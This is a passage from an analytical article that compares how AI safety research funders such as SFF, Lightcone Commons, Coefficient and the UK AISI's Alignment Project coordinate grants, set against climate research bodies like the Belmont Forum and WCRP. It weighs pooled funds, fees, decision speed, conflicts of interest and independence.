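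The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, has a more durable model. Its pooled fund draws on more than a dozen donors in several countries, and no single donor dominates. WCRP could hardly have adopted such a rule, but it has evidently not stopped Astralis from growing, since the foundation expected to move about $100 million in 2026.

SFF's funders share the work of judging applications but don't pool their money. Tallinn has funded it since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him for the main round of 2026. Twelve part-time recommenders advised the two men, who agreed to fund grants of $63.1 million to 114 organisations, with Tallinn paying $34.1 million. The organisers had expected $14–28 million. The round's Freedom Track came to $31.2 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million. Private donors can give more if they like the proposals, whereas funders in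 a Belmont Forum call mostly have to fit the projects to their pledges.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, has a similar process with more donors and 15 evaluators. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round on condition that others put in $10 million. The round now looks likely to distribute about $45 million. Tallinn's condition discourages free-riding, because a donor who holds back may also lose his money for the projects that donor wants. WCRP's contributors have no comparable incentive, since an academy that ignores the yearly letter does not reduce anyone else's payment.

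### The cost of coordination

None of these bodies closely resembles the JCRF. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project with its own staff. Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. The Belmont Forum's secretariat cost about the same, at 4–5%. A 5% fee on $45 million would bring in $2.25 million, although Lightcone gives large donors a discount and waived the fee for at least one fund.

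A percentage fee is much easier to collect from private donors than from public agencies, and nobody has to ask for contributions separately. But, like a levy on Belmont Forum calls, it brings in nothing if the donors skip a funding round.

The bulletin is the nearest thing to IGFA. Like IGFA's national reports, it lets funders see what the others are doing, but its compiler relies mostly on public information, and the public lists omit some of the largest grants. In early November 2026, Coefficient's grants database showed $240.6 million for the year from its main AI fund. It omitted a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Together, the two missing grants were worth almost as much as the total shown.

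AI safety funders should find it easier to list individual projects, which IGFA's members gave up doing, since Coefficient listed 232 relevant grants in 2025 and SFF listed 88. Telling other funders about a grant before making it would be even more useful, because they could then change their own plans. No public reporting rules stop private foundations from doing this in confidence, though they may not want to reveal which proposals they are about to reject.

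The table matches each climate device with its closest counterpart.

| Climate device | Counterpart in AI safety | Is the money pooled? | Who chooses the projects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCRF | None, but UK AISI's staff and Lightcone's fee cover similar costs | – | – |
| IGFA | Manifund's bulletin | No | Each funder |
| Belmont Forum call | Alignment Project | No | A panel and board, though funders may add their own scoring |
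| Real common pot | AI Safety Fund, Astralis | Yes | The fund's managers |
| None | SFF, Lightcone Commons | Not fully | Donors, after shared evaluators advise them |

### Borders of another kind

Private donors can pay researchers almost anywhere, so they avoid the constraint that shaped the Belmont Forum. Their own limits mostly concern the type of recipient or the politics of the work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers attributed this partly to friction within its parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. UK AISI cannot pay for lobbying, and subsidy law limits what it can give to businesses.

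These limits can leave gaps just as national rules do. A researcher without an employer may find that several large funders support only organisations. A joint process helps if, for each type of applicant, it includes at least one donor who can fund them. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, to be spent mostly through Lightcone's first round, and moved their applications there so that they did not have to start again with an unfamiliar funder.

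### When one funder is larger than the rest

WCRP has to persuade dozens of agencies, whereas in AI safety a single decision by Coefficient can shift more money than all the joint schemes combined. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly 2% of what the funders in the first table expect to give in 2026. The Belmont Forum's calls fund a similarly small share of global change research.

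A smaller foundation therefore has to think about how Coefficient will respond. Suppose a project needs $1 million and Coefficient is willing to pay all of it. If the foundation gives $400,000, Coefficient can give $600,000 and spend the $400,000 it saved on the next project on its list. The foundation has in effect paid for that next project, which it might not have chosen. It would have more influence if it funded good work that Coefficient did not want, but it would have to know which work that was. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, so there is often no rejected application for another funder to consider.

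A dominant funder can also arrange a division of labour quickly. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot, with a grant to run it, and now sends applicants there. By contrast, IGFA spent ten years trying to get its members to share the cost of one secretariat. But Coefficient had already given BlueDot $25.6 million, so BlueDot's judgement is not really independent of Coefficient's. BlueDot would also be at risk if Coefficient changed its mind about funding it, as WCRP was with its American grant.

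### Companies that pay for research on their own products

An AI company's role in a joint fund needs more care than a public agency's, because the company might lose customers or face new laws if researchers show that its models are dangerous. Public agencies seldom lose money because of what climate researchers discover.

OpenAI states that its grant to the Alignment Project did not influence how UK AISI selected projects. The timing supports this, since the reviews came before the grant. A company could still influence a fund through the subjects the fund covers, even if it never sees a proposal. The 11 projects that the AI Safety Fund announced in 2025 are largely tests, benchmarks and monitoring tools, which are useful and which the companies can use themselves. Tallinn also paid into that fund, but his priorities at SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. The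 four companies would probably not agree to pay for a campaign for speed limits. A shared fund tends to support what all its contributors can accept, so a donor with less popular aims has a good reason to keep some money outside it.

Some funders try to avoid the problem. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient, which also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate its shares in them to a malaria charity, so that it would have no financial interest in the policies its grants affect. By contrast, much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI.

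Expert advice is harder to separate. Zico Kolter, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, was on the board of OpenAI, one of the project's partners, when the project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. His research also had support from Schmidt Sciences, another partner. The advisers guide the direction of the research, and there is no sign that Kolter favoured anyone. But the field is so small that a rule against all such links would exclude many of the people best able to judge the work.

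### Whether a joint call can be fast enough

AI models change so quickly that a study can be out of date before a slow funder has paid for it. The table compares how long several schemes took, or planned to take. The times are measured from different starting points, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Scheme | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Belmont Forum's first call | Opening to planned start of projects | 14 months |
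| AI Safety Fund, second round | Calls to announcement of grants | About 12 months |
| Alignment Project | Launch to CIFAR's announcement of its awards | Almost 7 months |
| SFF, 2026 main round | Closing date to publication of results | 5 months |
| UK AISI's Challenge Fund | Application to decision, as planned | 8–10 weeks |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Closing date to expected recommendations | 2 months |
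| BlueDot's Rapid Grants | Application to decision, on average | 5 days |

Joint schemes are slower than a single funder making small grants, but the Alignment Project took about half as long as the Belmont Forum, even with more than 800 applications. UK AISI had hoped to tell applicants even sooner, by 19 November 2025. One institution ran the whole process, and its partners did not have to match the budget calendars of ten national agencies.

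For urgent cases, SFF gives about 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each for grants they can approve outside the main round. Lightcone also lets some invited people make immediate grants, which it reimburses from the next round. Both systems let applicants get a decision without waiting for a committee and leave larger decisions to joint review, and the Belmont Forum has nothing similar.

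### The case for coordinating more

When it launched the Alignment Project, the UK government argued that a coalition would help safety research keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. OpenAI similarly said that no single organisation can ensure that very advanced AI is safe. Both were promoting a fund they supported, but there are practical reasons to agree with them.

Funders could reduce the work that goes into failed applications. The Alignment Project, the second round of the AI Safety Fund and a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a new scheme at Manifund, together turned down roughly 1,380 applications. If each took two working days to write, which is only a guess, applicants spent more than 12 years of full-time work on them. Reviewers also had to read them all. Some of the same teams probably applied to more than one fund, and a shared form would have saved them time. Lightcone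 already imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai.

Funders of AI safety research may soon have too few people to review their grants properly. The 2026 figures in the first table work out to about $13 million for each member of staff, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one person for an expected $40 million. Sharing evaluators lets a small team draw on expertise it could not hire. This is a better reason to share them than saving money, because another reviewer costs very little compared with the grants.

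Different funders also review the same organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund. Each presumably made its own checks, but one set of financial and legal checks would have been enough for all five, even if each still wanted to judge the science.

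### The case for staying separate

Lisa Beckers, who runs a Berlin foundation that launched a €50 million fund in September 2026, called for "more independent capital" for people working on AI safety. As with climate agencies, having separate donors gives an unusual proposal more chances to be funded. OpenAI similarly wants outside teams to do foundational and "uncorrelated" research, in case today's dominant methods fail.

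The Alignment Project supports work ranging from economics to learning theory, so one joint fund can back varied ideas. But every proposal had to meet the same five criteria, including that the work should be actionable, with clear and tangible outputs. That could rule out the speculative research that OpenAI says it wants. A single set of criteria does less damage if researchers can also apply to funders with different ones.

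When funders share a process, one rejection can cut an applicant off from all of them. SFF's main round in 2026 had two donors behind it, so an applicant rejected in the process lost access to both. Its chief organiser, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applications that the evaluators recommended did not go forward. The organisers had asked a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on 30–35 proposed grants, and later said that their messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto the grants. One panel member, FAR.AI, was itself an SFF grantee.

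Applicants also have fewer independent chances of funding than a list of funders suggests. Moskovitz's money reaches them through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone. The head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences, and the head of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor is one of Lightcone's evaluators.

Giving many individuals small budgets is one way to keep some independence inside a joint scheme. If all 40 of SFF's Speculators saw an odd proposal, and each independently had a 2% chance of liking it, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A committee that needed a majority would almost certainly reject it.

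The same arithmetic applies to bad ideas. A poor rainfall study wastes money, but an AI safety project could do harm, for example by helping developers build more powerful systems or by turning the public against sensible rules. If any one of 40 people can approve such a project, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is funded. SFF's panel was meant for cases where people disagreed about whether a grant would do more good than harm. Funders could limit joint objections to such cases and leave each donor free to back work that the others merely find unpromising. They would still have to agree on which projects are dangerous, which people in this field disagree about more than almost anything else.
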